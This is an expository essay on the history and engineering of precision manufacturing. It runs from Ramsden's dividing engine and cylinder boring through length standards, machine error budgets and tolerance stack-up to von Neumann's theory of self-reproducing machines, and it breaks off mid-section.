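Ramsden used the closed circle to build his dividing engine, a machine for marking the scales of sextants and other instruments. Its main part was a horizontal wheel, 45 inches across, with 2,160 teeth around the rim. Six turns of a screw that engaged the teeth moved the wheel one degree. In his account, which Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Ramsden's Machine* reprinted in 1797, Ramsden explains how he made the teeth equal.

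He first drew a circle on the rim and divided it by hand into five parts, divided each of those into three, and then halved the parts four times, which gave 240 parts of nine teeth each. He trusted halving more than dividing by three or five, so he divided a second circle by halving alone, compared the two wherever their marks should coincide, and could see no difference.

To cut the teeth, he notched a hardened steel screw so that it worked like a saw. He pressed it against the rim, gave it nine turns, released it, reset the wheel to the next mark and repeated this around the whole rim. If the rim was too big by a whole tooth, or 600 arcseconds, resetting at 240 marks left an error of only 2.5 arcseconds at each. After three rounds, he left the screw engaged and drove the wheel round about 300 times. Because the screw cut several teeth at once, and the set kept changing, it gradually evened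 out the remaining errors.

Equalizing the teeth of a wheel also averages out errors, but the average is fixed in advance because a full circle is 360 degrees. If a wheel has 2,160 equal teeth, each must span a sixth of a degree. A screw has no such fixed total, so one that wears evenly against its nut may end up with a regular thread of the wrong pitch.

According to Grace's Guide's *Jesse Ramsden*, Ramsden's first dividing engine, finished in about 1766, had errors of up to three arcseconds, which didn't satisfy him. The second, finished by mid-1774, had a claimed error of under one arcsecond, which is about 2.8 μm, or a ten-thousandth of an inch, at the rim of the wheel. The second engine could divide a sextant in about half an hour, and according to Museo Galileo, even an unskilled worker could do this accurately. The Commissioners of Longitude paid Ramsden £615 on condition that he publish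 the design and teach other makers, but few craftsmen had the skill to reproduce it. John Troughton, Edward's elder brother, was one of those who did, in 1778.

Edward Troughton thought the engine would never be bettered for small instruments, but he wanted a method for large ones. *An Account of a Method of Dividing Astronomical and Other Instruments* (1809) describes a small roller that he ran around the edge of a circle to measure it. He could adjust the roller so well that it was less than one arcsecond out after several circuits, but along the way it was sometimes wrong by 30 arcseconds or more. He blamed uneven density in the brass.

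He kept the roller because its errors were the same every time. If it had measured the same stretch differently on different days, he wrote, "there would have been an end of it at once". So he fixed the main points by better means and used the roller only to fill in the short gaps between them.

Engineers now use closed circles to check machine tools. *A self-calibration scheme for two-dimensional free-form probing measurement* gives the example of a machine probe touching a round part at twelve points. Each reading combines an error in the part with an error in the machine, so twelve readings contain twenty-four unknowns. Turning the part by 30 degrees brings a different point to each of the twelve positions. This gives twelve more readings and no new unknowns, so engineers can separate the part's shape from the machine's errors. The method doesn't work as simply for an irregular part, because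 turning it brings the probe to new positions, with new machine errors.

### Bores

Before Wilkinson, a cylinder's bore depended on the rough casting. Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770* shows the best earlier practice, at the Carron ironworks in Scotland. The cutting head hung on the unsupported end of a shaft, so its weight made it cut mostly along the bottom. John Smeaton, the engineer who built the mill, had workers bore each cylinder four times, giving it a quarter turn between cuts. This spread the error around the cylinder, but the bore was still neither round nor straight.

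Wilkinson's bar had a bearing at each end, which corrected both faults. *Early Boring Mills*, from Grace's Guide, adds that the cutting head had to fit closely on the bar, since any looseness caused errors in the bore. Soft packing around the piston made up for the remaining error of about a millimetre.

A horizontal bar also sags. A solid cast-iron bar three metres long and 15 cm thick drops by about half a millimetre in the middle if only its ends are supported. The cutter still moves in circles, so the bore stays round, but its centre line follows the sag. The cylinder lay on its side under clamps while workers bored it, so it could change shape when they stood it upright. Boring was slow. When Boulton and Watt had their own large mill working in 1799, after three years of trouble with vibration, its first 64-inch cylinder took 27.5 days to bore.

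### How long the climb took

| Date | Work | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1774 | Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 9,500 μm |
| 1774 | Ramsden's second dividing engine | Under 3 μm at the rim (claimed) |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | A little over 1,000 μm |
| By about 1830 | Maudslay's bench micrometer | Could show differences of 25 μm or less |
| 1890s | A copy of the standard yard | About 0.5 μm |

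In 1775 engineers worked with hammer, chisel and file. They took about fifty years to reach a thousandth of an inch (25 μm), and then only in the best shops. Maudslay's micrometer, which his men called the Lord Chancellor because it settled disputes, had a screw of 100 threads to the inch and a dial with 100 divisions. It could be read to a ten-thousandth of an inch, though the screw may not have been that accurate. Nasmyth, who knew the instrument well, gave a thousandth as an example of what it could show and thought even this far beyond what engineering required. Ordinary shops took decades longer. In 1800, the year of Maudslay's improved lathe, someone in England built a wooden pole lathe of the kind turners had used for centuries, and it was still in use in 1879.

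The table doesn't run in order, because instrument makers were working to a few micrometres while engine builders accepted errors of a millimetre. Much of the progress in precision consisted of applying methods that worked on a brass circle to large pieces of iron.

Greater accuracy required better materials. The Coalbrookdale ironworks kept breaking its boring bars, and in 1734 it ordered one made of tough wrought iron. Maudslay made his lathes entirely of metal because wooden frames bent too easily. A screw that cuts teeth must be made of hardened steel, which has to be finished with abrasives. Ramsden, for example, ground his steel spindles into the socket at the centre of the wheel.

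Skill was harder to supply than iron. Ramsden shaped his wheel with hand-held tools, apparently on a wooden lathe, and although every step was published, only a few successful copies were made. Maudslay's methods spread largely through the people he trained, including Whitworth and Nasmyth. The work also needed money, which came from rewards for Ramsden's engine and Maudslay's screw, and from a large Admiralty contract for machines to make pulley blocks that kept Maudslay busy for years. Holtzapffel, who knew the trade, wrote that Maudslay kept working on the screw "at an enormous expense" until his death.

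### Length

Comparing objects gives ratios but no unit, whether the comparison involves a modern machine tool or a set of flat plates. In *A self-calibration scheme to monitor long-term changes in linear and rotary axis*, Onishi, Ibaraki and colleagues (2022) find the shape of an uncalibrated test piece and most of the machine's errors, but they can't find the piece's size without giving the machine one known length.

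For most of history the known length was an object. Machinery's *Measuring Tools* (1910), a handbook for machinists, describes how Britain lost and replaced one. An Act of 1824 made a particular brass bar the standard yard. If the bar was lost or damaged, a new one had to be made by reference to a pendulum that beat seconds in London, whose length was supposed to be 39.1393 inches. The bar was lost when the Houses of Parliament burned down in 1834. By then scientists had found mistakes in the pendulum measurement, so they rebuilt the yard by comparing several old scales and bars that had survived. The replacement became the legal standard in 1855.

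French surveyors set out to make the metre one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator, and during the Revolution they measured part of the meridian through Paris. Later surveys showed that the length of their platinum bar was slightly off, but it remained the standard because comparing two bars was much easier than measuring the Earth again.

An ordinary manufacturer could copy a bar if it worked carefully. In 1893 the toolmaker Brown & Sharpe gave the job to O. J. Beale, who set gold plugs into steel bars and marked fine lines on them under a microscope. His first bar was 0.00061 inch (15 μm) too long over a yard, and the next was off by only 0.00002 inch (0.5 μm). To get an inch, gauge makers divided the yard into two, each half into three, and each of those parts into six. At least three leading firms did this independently, and their inches agreed closely.

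Temperature complicates all this because different metals expand by different amounts. The bronze yard kept in the United States grew by 0.000342 inch (8.7 μm) for each degree Fahrenheit, and an iron one by only 0.000221 inch. Checking steel parts against a steel standard avoids most of the difficulty if both are at the same temperature, because they expand together.

Light gave better natural standards of length than the pendulum or the Earth. Each kind of atom gives off light at particular wavelengths, which are the same everywhere, and an interferometer can count those wavelengths along an object. In 1960 the metre was redefined as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange-red light from krypton. Since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Light covers 30 cm in a billionth of a second, which is too fast to time accurately over a workbench, so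 workshops use lasers of known frequency and calculate the wavelength from the fixed speed of light.

A builder cut off from standards laboratories would have several ways to recover the metre. The easiest is to find an object made to a known size, such as a common skateboard bearing, which is 22 mm across to within about 9 μm. A pendulum that takes one second for each swing is about 0.994 m long, but its length depends on gravity, which varies by half a percent between the equator and the poles. The builder can allow for latitude and height, but the effect of local rocks on gravity would often still leave an error of tens of micrometres in a metre. With a lamp or laser whose wavelength is listed in a book, the builder could get much closer, perhaps to a micrometre, provided they could make an interferometer and count many fringes.

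For many purposes the builder's metre doesn't have to match the standard one. If everyone in an isolated industry uses a metre that is 0.1% too long, every shaft and every hole is 0.1% too large, and they still fit each other. But a 22 mm bearing from outside the industry would be loose, because the housing bored for it would be 22 μm too big. Optical parts would also need correcting, because they have to match real wavelengths of light.

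The local unit also has to stay the same. Comparing several bars now and then shows whether one has changed, though not whether they have all changed together. Checking them against a wavelength of light can reveal a shared change, so it is worth doing even if nobody needs the unit to match the true metre.

### Correction by software

Maudslay's lever corrected one error in one screw. A computer-controlled machine can correct errors in every direction it moves, using a table of numbers in place of the bar. *Machine tool calibration* (Gao, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2023) reviews how this works. Technicians measure the machine's unwanted motions, use a mathematical model to calculate how far these put the tool out of place, then change the tool's path to cancel the error. The controller can make the change while the machine runs, or other software can rewrite the cutting program beforehand.

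A slide that should move in a straight line can have six errors. It can travel too far or not far enough, drift sideways, drift up or down, or rotate slightly about any of three axes. A machine with three slides therefore has eighteen errors, which vary along each slide, and the three angles between the slides may not be exactly square.

The model adds these up. For two slides, *x* and *y*, the self-calibration paper on free-form parts gives the error in the *x* direction as

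*E*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) + *S*(*y*) − *yθ*.

Here *P* is the error in how far the *x* slide travels, *S* is the sideways drift of the *y* slide, and *θ* is the angle, in radians, by which the two slides are out of square. Suppose that at *x* = 300 mm and *y* = 400 mm, *P* is +8 μm, *S* is −3 μm and *θ* is 30 microradians. The last term is −12 μm, and the total is −7 μm. The tool would stop 7 μm short, so the controller sends it to 300.007 mm. Because the model combines separate measurements of each slide, nobody has to measure every point in the machine's working space.

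Repeatability limits how much correction can improve a machine. Suppose a machine's systematic errors are typically 20 μm and its random errors are 2 μm. If technicians measure it four times and average the results, random error leaves their error map wrong by about 1 μm. After correction, the machine's typical error is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 μm, a ninth of what it was. Poyneer and colleagues' X-ray mirror improved even more, with an error 27 times smaller after correction.

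This is harder to do in a machine shop than in an optics laboratory, mostly because of heat. Motors, bearings and cutting warm the machine, as do the room and the people in it. Gao and colleagues attribute 40% to 70% of the error in finished parts to heat. If the machine in the example warms up after calibration and shifts by 5 μm, its error rises from 2.2 to 5.5 μm, and most of the gain is lost. The controller can correct for this too, but only if it has temperature readings and a good model of how the machine responds, or if someone measures the machine again.

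Software cannot correct some errors. A machine with three straight slides can move the tool to the right place, but it cannot correct a tilt, because none of its slides can turn the tool. Vibration is usually too fast for a table of positions to cancel.

Machines can do much of the measuring themselves. Many five-axis machines, which can also turn and tilt the work, come with a touch probe and a routine for finding errors in their rotating parts. But the usual routine assumes that the straight slides are perfect, so it can attribute a slide's error to the rotating table. Onishi and colleagues avoid this by probing a roughly cylindrical test piece with the table at different angles, and they used the method to monitor one machine for half a year. They also quote an earlier warning from Bringmann and Knapp, "You have to pay for bad axes twice!", meaning that a poor slide spoils both the parts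 it cuts and the measurements needed to correct it.

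## How small errors add up inside one machine

A lathe cuts a shaft to size only if the tip of its tool is in the right place relative to the steel. The tool sits in a holder, the holder sits on a carriage, and the carriage sits on the bed, which also carries the spindle that grips the shaft. Engineers call this chain of parts the structural loop. Slocum (2000) points out in *Understanding and modeling errors in machines* that long, open loops are less stiff and less accurate. Any part of the loop that is misshapen, bends, warms up or wears can move the tool relative to the shaft.

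### How errors reach the work

A lathe's carriage follows the shape of its guide tracks, but faults that move the tool horizontally matter far more than faults that move it vertically. Suppose the lathe is turning a shaft with a radius *R* of 10 mm. If a bowed track pushes the tool 100 μm towards the shaft, the radius comes out 100 μm too small. If the track lets the tool sink by the same distance *h*, the tool meets the shaft slightly below its centre line, and the radius is wrong by only about *h*²/2*R*, or 0.5 μm. Kurfess (2002), in *Precision Manufacturing*, calls the horizontal direction sensitive and the vertical one nonsensitive. On a machine that bores holes with a rotating tool, the sensitive direction turns with the tool, so the builder can't neglect errors in either direction.

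The spindle's axis also wanders a little as it turns. If it moves towards the tool and back twice in each turn, the shaft comes out oval. Technicians measure this by holding a probe against a precision ball on the spindle, but the ball isn't perfectly round. Another reversal, which Kurfess credits to Donaldson, separates the spindle's error from the ball's. Technicians move both the ball and the probe to the opposite side and take a second reading, in which the spindle's error changes sign but the ball's doesn't.

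Cutting forces push the tool and the work apart. If a steel shaft 20 mm thick sticks out 100 mm from the chuck, a sideways force of 100 newtons (about the weight of 10 kg) bends its free end by 21 μm. The tool removes less metal there, so the free end comes out about 42 μm thicker than the end at the chuck. The machine bends too, usually at its weakest point. Kurfess notes that a massive lathe may hold its tool with only a few small screws. If the bed moves 1 μm for every 500 newtons and the tool holder moves 1 μm for every 50, a force of 200 newtons moves the bed 0.4 μm and the holder 4 μm. Doubling the bed's stiffness would reduce the total movement by 0.2 μm, while doubling the holder's would reduce it by 2 μm.

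Heat is harder to deal with because it keeps changing. Bryan (1967), in *International Status of Thermal Error Research*, describes a test by J. Tlusty of Prague, who ground a 210 mm hole in each of 15 workpieces. The diameters varied with the temperature of the coolant, which picked up heat from the grinding and fell on the slide that carried the wheel. A sheet-metal guard over the slide cut the scatter from about 30 μm to about 6 μm.

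That measurement is better evidence than the 40% to 70% share of error that Gao and colleagues attribute to heat. In Bryan's survey, the same range is one expert's account of his own experience, and another expert guessed 50% to 60%. Heat almost certainly matters, though, and the proceedings of the *4th International Conference on Thermal Issues in Machine Tools (ICTIMT2025)* still treat it as the main influence on precision.

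Wear adds error more slowly. Slocum notes that a sliding surface with sharp peaks wears quickly, while one with flat tops separated by valleys, much like a scraped surface, wears slowly. A lathe bed usually wears most near the spindle, where the carriage spends most of its time. If both tracks wear equally, the tool only sinks, which hardly affects the shaft, but if one track wears more, the carriage tips.

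### How a tilt grows with distance

Suppose the front track has worn 30 μm more than the back one, and the tracks are 300 mm apart. The carriage then tips by 100 microradians. A tool 200 mm above the tracks moves sideways by 20 μm, and the shaft's diameter changes by 40 μm, which is more than the 30 μm of wear that caused it.

The same thing happens when a machine measures its position at some distance from the tool. The resulting mistake is called Abbe error, after Ernst Abbe, a co-founder of the optical firm Zeiss. If the scale is a distance *A* from the tool and the carriage tilts by an angle *θ*, the error is

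*E* = *A* sin *θ* ≈ *Aθ*,

with *θ* in radians. A tilt of 10 microradians, about what a hair under one end of a seven-metre plank would cause, puts a tool 300 mm from its scale 3 μm out of place. Distance is what makes the tilt harmful. If the scale were in line with the tool but pointed 10 microradians away from the direction of travel, the error over 300 mm would be *Lθ*²/2, which is less than the width of an atom.

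Abbe error is one reason a micrometer is usually more accurate than a caliper. The micrometer's screw is in line with the part it measures, while the caliper's scale is off to one side, so any looseness in the sliding jaw affects the reading. Kurfess warns that replacing a machine's old position gauges with glass scales ten times finer can make the machine less accurate if the new scales have to be mounted farther from the tool.

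A designer can reduce Abbe error by moving the scale closer, making the tracks straighter, or measuring the tilt and correcting for it in software. Kurfess prefers to move the scale first, because straighter tracks are expensive. Heat can also cause tilt. Slocum calculates that a cast-iron plate one metre square and 0.3 m thick bulges by 1.5 μm if its top is a third of a degree warmer than its underside. Its edges then slope by 6.1 microradians, so a one-metre column standing at the edge would lean by 6 μm at the top, four times the height of the bulge.

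### The error budget

Before building a machine, designers need to know whether all these errors together will be acceptable. They draw up an error budget, which is a list of the sources of error with an estimate of how far each will move the tool in a given direction. Kurfess adds systematic errors with their signs, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For random errors, he takes the square root of the sum of their squares, as with the threads in Maudslay's long nut.

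The table shows a budget for an imaginary lathe whose tool may be up to 10 μm out of place.

| Source | Kind of error | Effect at the tool (μm) |
|---|---|---|
| Bowed guide track | Systematic | +4 |
| Tilt of 10 microradians, 300 mm from the scale | Systematic | +3 |
| Bending of the tool holder | Systematic | −2 |
| Changes of temperature | Random | 2 |
| Spindle motion | Random | 2 |
| Positioning of the carriage | Random | 1 |

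The systematic errors add up to 5 μm. The random errors, given as standard deviations, combine to √(4 + 4 + 1), or 3 μm. If the designer allows for two standard deviations, the total is 5 + 6 = 11 μm, which is too much. A perfect positioning system would reduce the total only to 10.7 μm. Moving the scale to within 100 mm of the tool would reduce it to 9 μm, probably for much less money.

*Principles and Techniques for Designing Precision Machines* (Hale, 1999) credits the use of error budgets for machine tools to the team that built the Large Optics Diamond Turning Machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. This lathe cuts mirrors up to 1.6 m across with a rated accuracy of 28 nanometres. The designers listed every source of error they could think of and used the budget to decide where to focus their effort.

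The lathe had to be more accurate than anyone could make its parts, so the team calibrated the lathe's optical straight edges and corrected for their errors in software. They mounted the measuring instruments on a separate frame that carried no cutting load, and kept the cooling water's temperature steady to within a thousandth of a degree Fahrenheit. The National Bureau of Standards (1985) later tested how accurately the machine moved, but without cutting any parts.

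Hale also worked on an ordinary production machine, a Cincinnati Milacron machining centre. The team used an error budget to track progress and reduced the machine's errors nearly tenfold. The largest gains came from controlling the temperature of the air, the coolant and the machine itself. Realigning the slides to make them square removed most of the geometric error, and a software map corrected the rest.

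Hale admits that designers drawing up an error budget can usually give only an upper limit for each error and perhaps a rough idea of how fast it varies, so any rule for adding the errors is speculative. The budget also omits any source of error that nobody thought of, which in effect treats it as zero.

### Tolerance stack-up

Designers use an error budget to predict how a machine will perform when it runs. They also have to predict whether its parts will fit together. Tolerance stack-up is the combined effect of many parts' deviations on one critical dimension of an assembly.

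Suppose ten spacers sit end to end on a shaft, and each may be up to 0.05 mm longer or shorter than its design length. In the worst case all ten are at the same limit, and the row is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 mm out. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, gives the general rule as

*T* = |*a*₁|*T*₁ + |*a*₂|*T*₂ + … + |*a*ₙ|*T*ₙ.

Each *T*ᵢ is the tolerance of one part, and *a*ᵢ is how far the critical dimension moves when that part changes by one unit. For the spacers, every *a*ᵢ is 1. If every part passes inspection, the assembly is certain to be within this limit, and a simple gauge is enough to check each part. But the guarantee is expensive, because to keep the row within 0.16 mm, the shop would have to make every spacer to 0.016 mm.

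Ten spacers chosen at random will almost never all be at the same limit. The root-sum-square rule allows for this:

*T* = √(*a*₁²*T*₁² + *a*₂²*T*₂² + … + *a*ₙ²*T*ₙ²).

For the spacers this is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16 mm, less than a third of the worst case. The rule assumes that the errors are independent, centred on the design length, and follow a bell curve, with the tolerance equal to three standard deviations (Lestrade used two). If these assumptions hold, 99.73% of rows will be within 0.16 mm.

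Scholz says that results in practice are usually worse than this. One reason is that the lengths may be more spread out than in a bell curve. If every length within the tolerance is equally likely, the figure rises from 0.16 to 0.27 mm. Another reason is that people are optimistic about their machines. Scholz cites an engineer named Bender, who found that when operators were asked what tolerance they could hold, they typically gave about two-thirds of the true spread. Bender therefore multiplied the root-sum-square figure by 1.5.

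A shared bias does more damage, because it doesn't average out. If one badly set machine makes all ten spacers 0.01 mm too long, the row is 0.1 mm too long before any random error. Let *η* be the bias as a fraction of the tolerance, here 0.2. Scholz's formula for this case is

*T* = *η* × (worst-case sum) + (1 − *η*) × (root-sum-square).

The second term shrinks because biased parts must have less scatter to pass inspection. The next table shows how the bias comes to dominate as the number of parts grows.

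| Number of spacers | Worst case | Root-sum-square | With a shared bias of 0.01 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 mm | 0.16 mm | 0.23 mm |
| 100 | 5 mm | 0.5 mm | 1.4 mm |

Skewed errors have a similar effect. Machinists who approach a size from above tend to stop cutting as soon as the part passes. Suppose spacers are most common at the upper limit of length and steadily rarer toward the lower limit. The average spacer is then 0.017 mm too long and the average row 0.17 mm too long. Under the root-sum-square rule, nearly all rows should be within 0.16 mm of the intended length, but more than half are too long by more than that, even though every spacer is within its tolerance.

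When the formulas don't apply, designers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random length for each spacer from a realistic distribution, adds the lengths up, and repeats this thousands of times to see how many rows fail. This also works when the critical dimension isn't a sum of part lengths, such as the distance between the centres of two holes. But simulating 10,000 rows with a true failure rate of 27 in 10,000 typically gives 22 to 32 failures, so estimating the rate of rare failures takes many runs. And if the program picks ten independent lengths when one badly set machine cuts all ten spacers, it has the same flaw as the root-sum-square rule. It must instead pick the shared bias once for each row and add it to every part.

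### How builders avoid tight tolerances

Builders rarely make every part precise enough for the worst case. They often let the errors add up and then correct the total. In the spacer example, a worker can measure the gap left at the end of the row and fill it with a shim, a thin piece of metal chosen for its thickness. If the shims come in steps of 0.02 mm, the remaining error is at most 0.01 mm plus any error in the measurement, no matter how imprecise the spacers are. But someone has to measure each assembly, and again whenever a spacer is replaced.

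An adjustment screw can replace a stock of many shims. If its thread advances 0.5 mm per turn, a fiftieth of a turn moves a part by 0.01 mm. The screw takes time to set, and it can loosen or make the structural loop less stiff.

In selective assembly, workers sort finished parts by size and match them. Suppose shafts and holes each vary by 10 μm either way, so the clearance between them varies by 20 μm either way. If workers sort both into five groups, each 4 μm wide, and fit the smallest shafts to the smallest holes and so on up, the clearance varies by only 4 μm either way. Makers of ball bearings use this method to match balls to rings. The method requires measuring every part, and some parts are left over if a group has more shafts than holes, or the reverse. A replacement part must also come from the same group as the original.

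Machining after assembly removes the accumulated error in one cut. Slocum gives the example of engine parts that workers bolt together, machine, take apart and reassemble. The bearings that hold a crankshaft need to be in line, so the factory bolts on their caps and bores them all in one pass. The separate parts can then be fairly rough, but each cap fits properly only on its own engine. Scraping two sliding surfaces to fit each other has the same drawback and takes many hours of skilled handwork.

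A good design can make some of this work unnecessary. A solid object can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so six well-placed contacts are enough to fix its position. For example, three balls under a part can rest in three V-shaped grooves, with two contacts in each. Even if the grooves are slightly misplaced, the part returns to almost the same place each time, so one measurement can correct the error. But the whole load rests on six small spots, where the stress can be high.

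Where loads are heavy, designers may instead use many contacts that flex slightly, so their errors average out as they did in Maudslay's nut. Slocum's example is a pair of toothed rings that clamp together to hold a rotating table at fixed angles. Extra contacts do harm if they can't flex. For example, a carriage on two rigid tracks that aren't parallel binds and wears quickly.

### How variation passes along a production line

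A part that goes through several workstations can pick up an error at each one. It can also carry an error from one station to the next, because a station often holds the part by features that an earlier station made.

Suppose the first station drills two holes 500 mm apart in a car panel and puts one of them 0.1 mm too high. The second station hangs the panel on those holes, so the panel tilts by 0.2 milliradians. A bracket that the second station attaches 1,500 mm from the correct hole is then 0.3 mm out of place, even though the second station added no error.

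Engineers call the study of such effects stream of variation. Camelio, Hu and Ceglarek (2003), in *Modeling Variation Propagation of Multi-Station Assembly Systems*, describe an early model by Mantripragada and Whitney for rigid parts, whose errors consist only of shifts and rotations. Jianjun Shi and colleagues developed a related model. Ceglarek, Huang and colleagues (2004), in *Time-Based Competition in Multistage Manufacturing*, give its main equation as

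*X*(*k*) = *A*(*k* − 1)*X*(*k* − 1) + *B*(*k*)*U*(*k*) + *W*(*k*).

*X*(*k*) lists all the part's errors after station *k*. *U*(*k*) contains the new errors from the pins and clamps that hold the part there, and *B*(*k*) describes how those errors move the part. *A*(*k* − 1) describes how old errors change when the part moves to a new set of pins. In the panel example, it multiplies the hole's error by three. *W*(*k*) covers anything the model leaves out.

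The equation also helps engineers find faults, because each bad pin produces its own pattern of errors in the finished product. Ceglarek and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated panels, with one faulty pin at the first of three stations. They treated each pattern as a direction in space and measured the angles between these directions and the simulated errors. The errors were within 3 degrees of the pattern for the faulty pin and 18 degrees from the next closest pattern.

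They also studied the side panel of a sport utility vehicle. For the layout from a US factory, they calculated an index of 6.14 for how strongly variation in the locating pins affected the finished panel. Using a different hole to hold the rear section reduced the index to 3.33, and the best of the three layouts they tried reduced it to 3.13. Distance is probably part of the reason again. The two holes that supported the finished panel for measurement were about 1.8 m apart in the old layout and 2.7 m in the best new one, so the same error at a pin tilted the panel less. The index compares variances, so halving it would reduce typical errors by only about 29%. These figures are calculations, and Ceglarek and colleagues don't report that the factory made the change.

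Yang, Jin and Li (2017), in *A modification of DMVs based state space model of variation propagation*, compared a similar model with measurements of a machined part. The model predicted deviations of −9 μm on one face and 25 μm on another, and they describe the difference from the measured values as very small. The test covered only two faces, but it shows that the method can work on real parts at the scale of ordinary machining.

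Many factories use several identical machines at each stage, so parts can take different routes through the line. *Stream of Variation Modeling and Analysis of Serial-Parallel Multistage Manufacturing Systems* (Huang and Shi, 2004) extended the model to these lines. Mixed routes could even help with the ten spacers, because independent biases from ten different machines would partly cancel, while the bias of a single machine would add up across all ten.

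### Stack-up and inheritance

Stack-up combines the errors of the parts within one machine. If a builder makes a hundred machines from parts that independently meet the same drawings, the row of spacers in the hundredth machine is as likely to be within 0.16 mm as the row in the first.

A machine can pass its errors on to the machines it makes, and stack-up can enlarge them. If a lathe cuts every spacer 0.01 mm too long, a row of ten spacers in the next lathe will be 0.1 mm too long. The inherited error has then grown tenfold in a single generation. The new lathe will pass this error on only if it affects the position of the cutting tool and nobody corrects it in the lathe or in the parts the lathe cuts.

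## What von Neumann's theory of self-reproduction says about errors

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He gave three talks on this to friends in Princeton in June 1948 and lectured on it at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He then began a manuscript on a more abstract version, which was unfinished when he died in 1957. Arthur Burks edited the lectures and the manuscript, worked out how to complete the design, and published the result as a book in 1966. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, credits von Neumann with founding the theory almost single-handedly.

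Von Neumann's theory is about how a self-reproducing machine is organized and has little to do with precision. It matters for inherited error because it separates a machine's design from its body.

### A machine that builds itself

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a tool that welds parts and a tool that cuts them. The machine identifies a part by touching it and checking how it responds. For example, a girder doesn't pass on a signal, and a muscle contracts when it receives one.

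The machine carries a description, which is a chain of girders. A side piece on a link stands for 1, and a bare link stands for 0. Three units work with it:

- The constructor reads the description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier turns one description into two, whatever the description contains.
- The controller runs the other two in the right order.

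Suppose the machine has a description of another machine, X. The controller first has the copier make two copies of the description. It then has the constructor build X from one of them. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

If X is the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the offspring has all three units and a description of them, so it can reproduce in the same way. Von Neumann avoided circularity by designing the units to work with any description before he chose which one to give them.

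The parent gives away its last description, so it can't reproduce again. Burks pointed out that having the copier make three copies solves this.

### Why the machine uses its description twice

Von Neumann's machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier can copy a page in any language. The description therefore has to cover only the three units and not itself. This avoids an apparent infinite regress, in which a complete plan of the machine would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on.

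Von Neumann also considered a machine shop that would copy an object directly, by searching over it and listing its parts. He preferred working from a description for two practical reasons. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones are already listed, while a description is a chain with an obvious order. Probing a working machine may also set it off and change it during the inspection.

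Von Neumann suspected that direct copying would also run into logical paradoxes, but he never proved it. He was probably too pessimistic, since *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) lists a later design that reproduces by inspecting itself.

Copying an object also copies its wear. If a shaft in the parent has lost 10 μm, an inspector that measures it will list the worn size, and the offspring will start with a shaft of that size. A machine that works from a description uses the original size as its target.

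According to von Neumann, a random fault in the machine's body usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A fault in the description produces a different offspring, which is sterile if the fault affects one of the three units. But the description may also include an extra device that the machine makes as a by-product. A fault in that part of the description passes to every later generation, and von Neumann compared it to a mutation.

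Von Neumann didn't discuss a copier that still works but makes mistakes. Such a copier would turn a fault in the body into a fault in the description, so the separation between the two depends on the copier's accuracy.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann noticed that two opposite conclusions both seemed obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a constructor needs a full description of its product as well as the means to follow it, which suggests that machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. Yet living things reproduce, and over time some have become far more complicated than their ancestors.

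Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make their equals or something more complicated.

Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean roughly how difficult a machine's tasks can be, though he thought the claim would hold even for a simple count of parts. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts if there were one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. The number depends heavily on what counts as a part. *From Idea to Reality* reports a figure of about 200,000 squares for his later design, which is laid out on a grid.

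Von Neumann's design supports the second half of the claim by showing that a machine can make its equal. If the parent's description includes a device that the parent lacks, the offspring is more complicated than the parent, although the plan for the device was already in that description.

Von Neumann never proved the first half of his claim, that everything below some size can make only simpler things. Growing crystals seem to contradict it, because they are very simple yet repeat their own structure. He excluded them by requiring that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, argues that he was looking for the threshold at which evolution becomes possible, since he considered mere self-copying trivial. He acknowledged in his manuscript that his methods could show that a design exists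 but not that it is the smallest possible. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy later developed a formal version of the threshold.

Passing the threshold doesn't make a machine accurate. A lathe with a million parts and a worn bed still cuts tapered shafts.

### What the theory leaves out

Von Neumann's first machine takes all its parts ready-made from an unlimited stock, in which every girder is exactly the right length. When a muscle contracts, it shrinks to exactly zero length, so the two points it joins meet perfectly. Real parts would leave gaps, and the gaps would add up. In terms of closure, the machine supplies its own information and assembly, but all its parts are vitamin parts.

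Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that taking the parts as given left out half the problem, and perhaps the more important half. He also set aside fuel and energy. *From Idea to Reality* adds that the machine can't maintain itself and that damage from outside would easily disable it. Freitas and Merkle call von Neumann's account of this version very informal.

The manuscript replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of squares, an idea from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states that builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid.

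This made rigorous proofs possible, but it removed any remaining physical dimensions. A square can't wear or expand with heat, and there are no intermediate states, so a copy either matches the original or doesn't. The design was too large for the computers of the time. Pesavento published the first working version, with some simplifications, in 1995.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Von Neumann treated errors separately from self-reproduction. In his Illinois lectures he considered a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each acting 100,000 times a second, in which any single failure ruins the result. To run for seven hours, it would need tubes that fail no more than about once in ten trillion actions, and he didn't think real tubes were that good.

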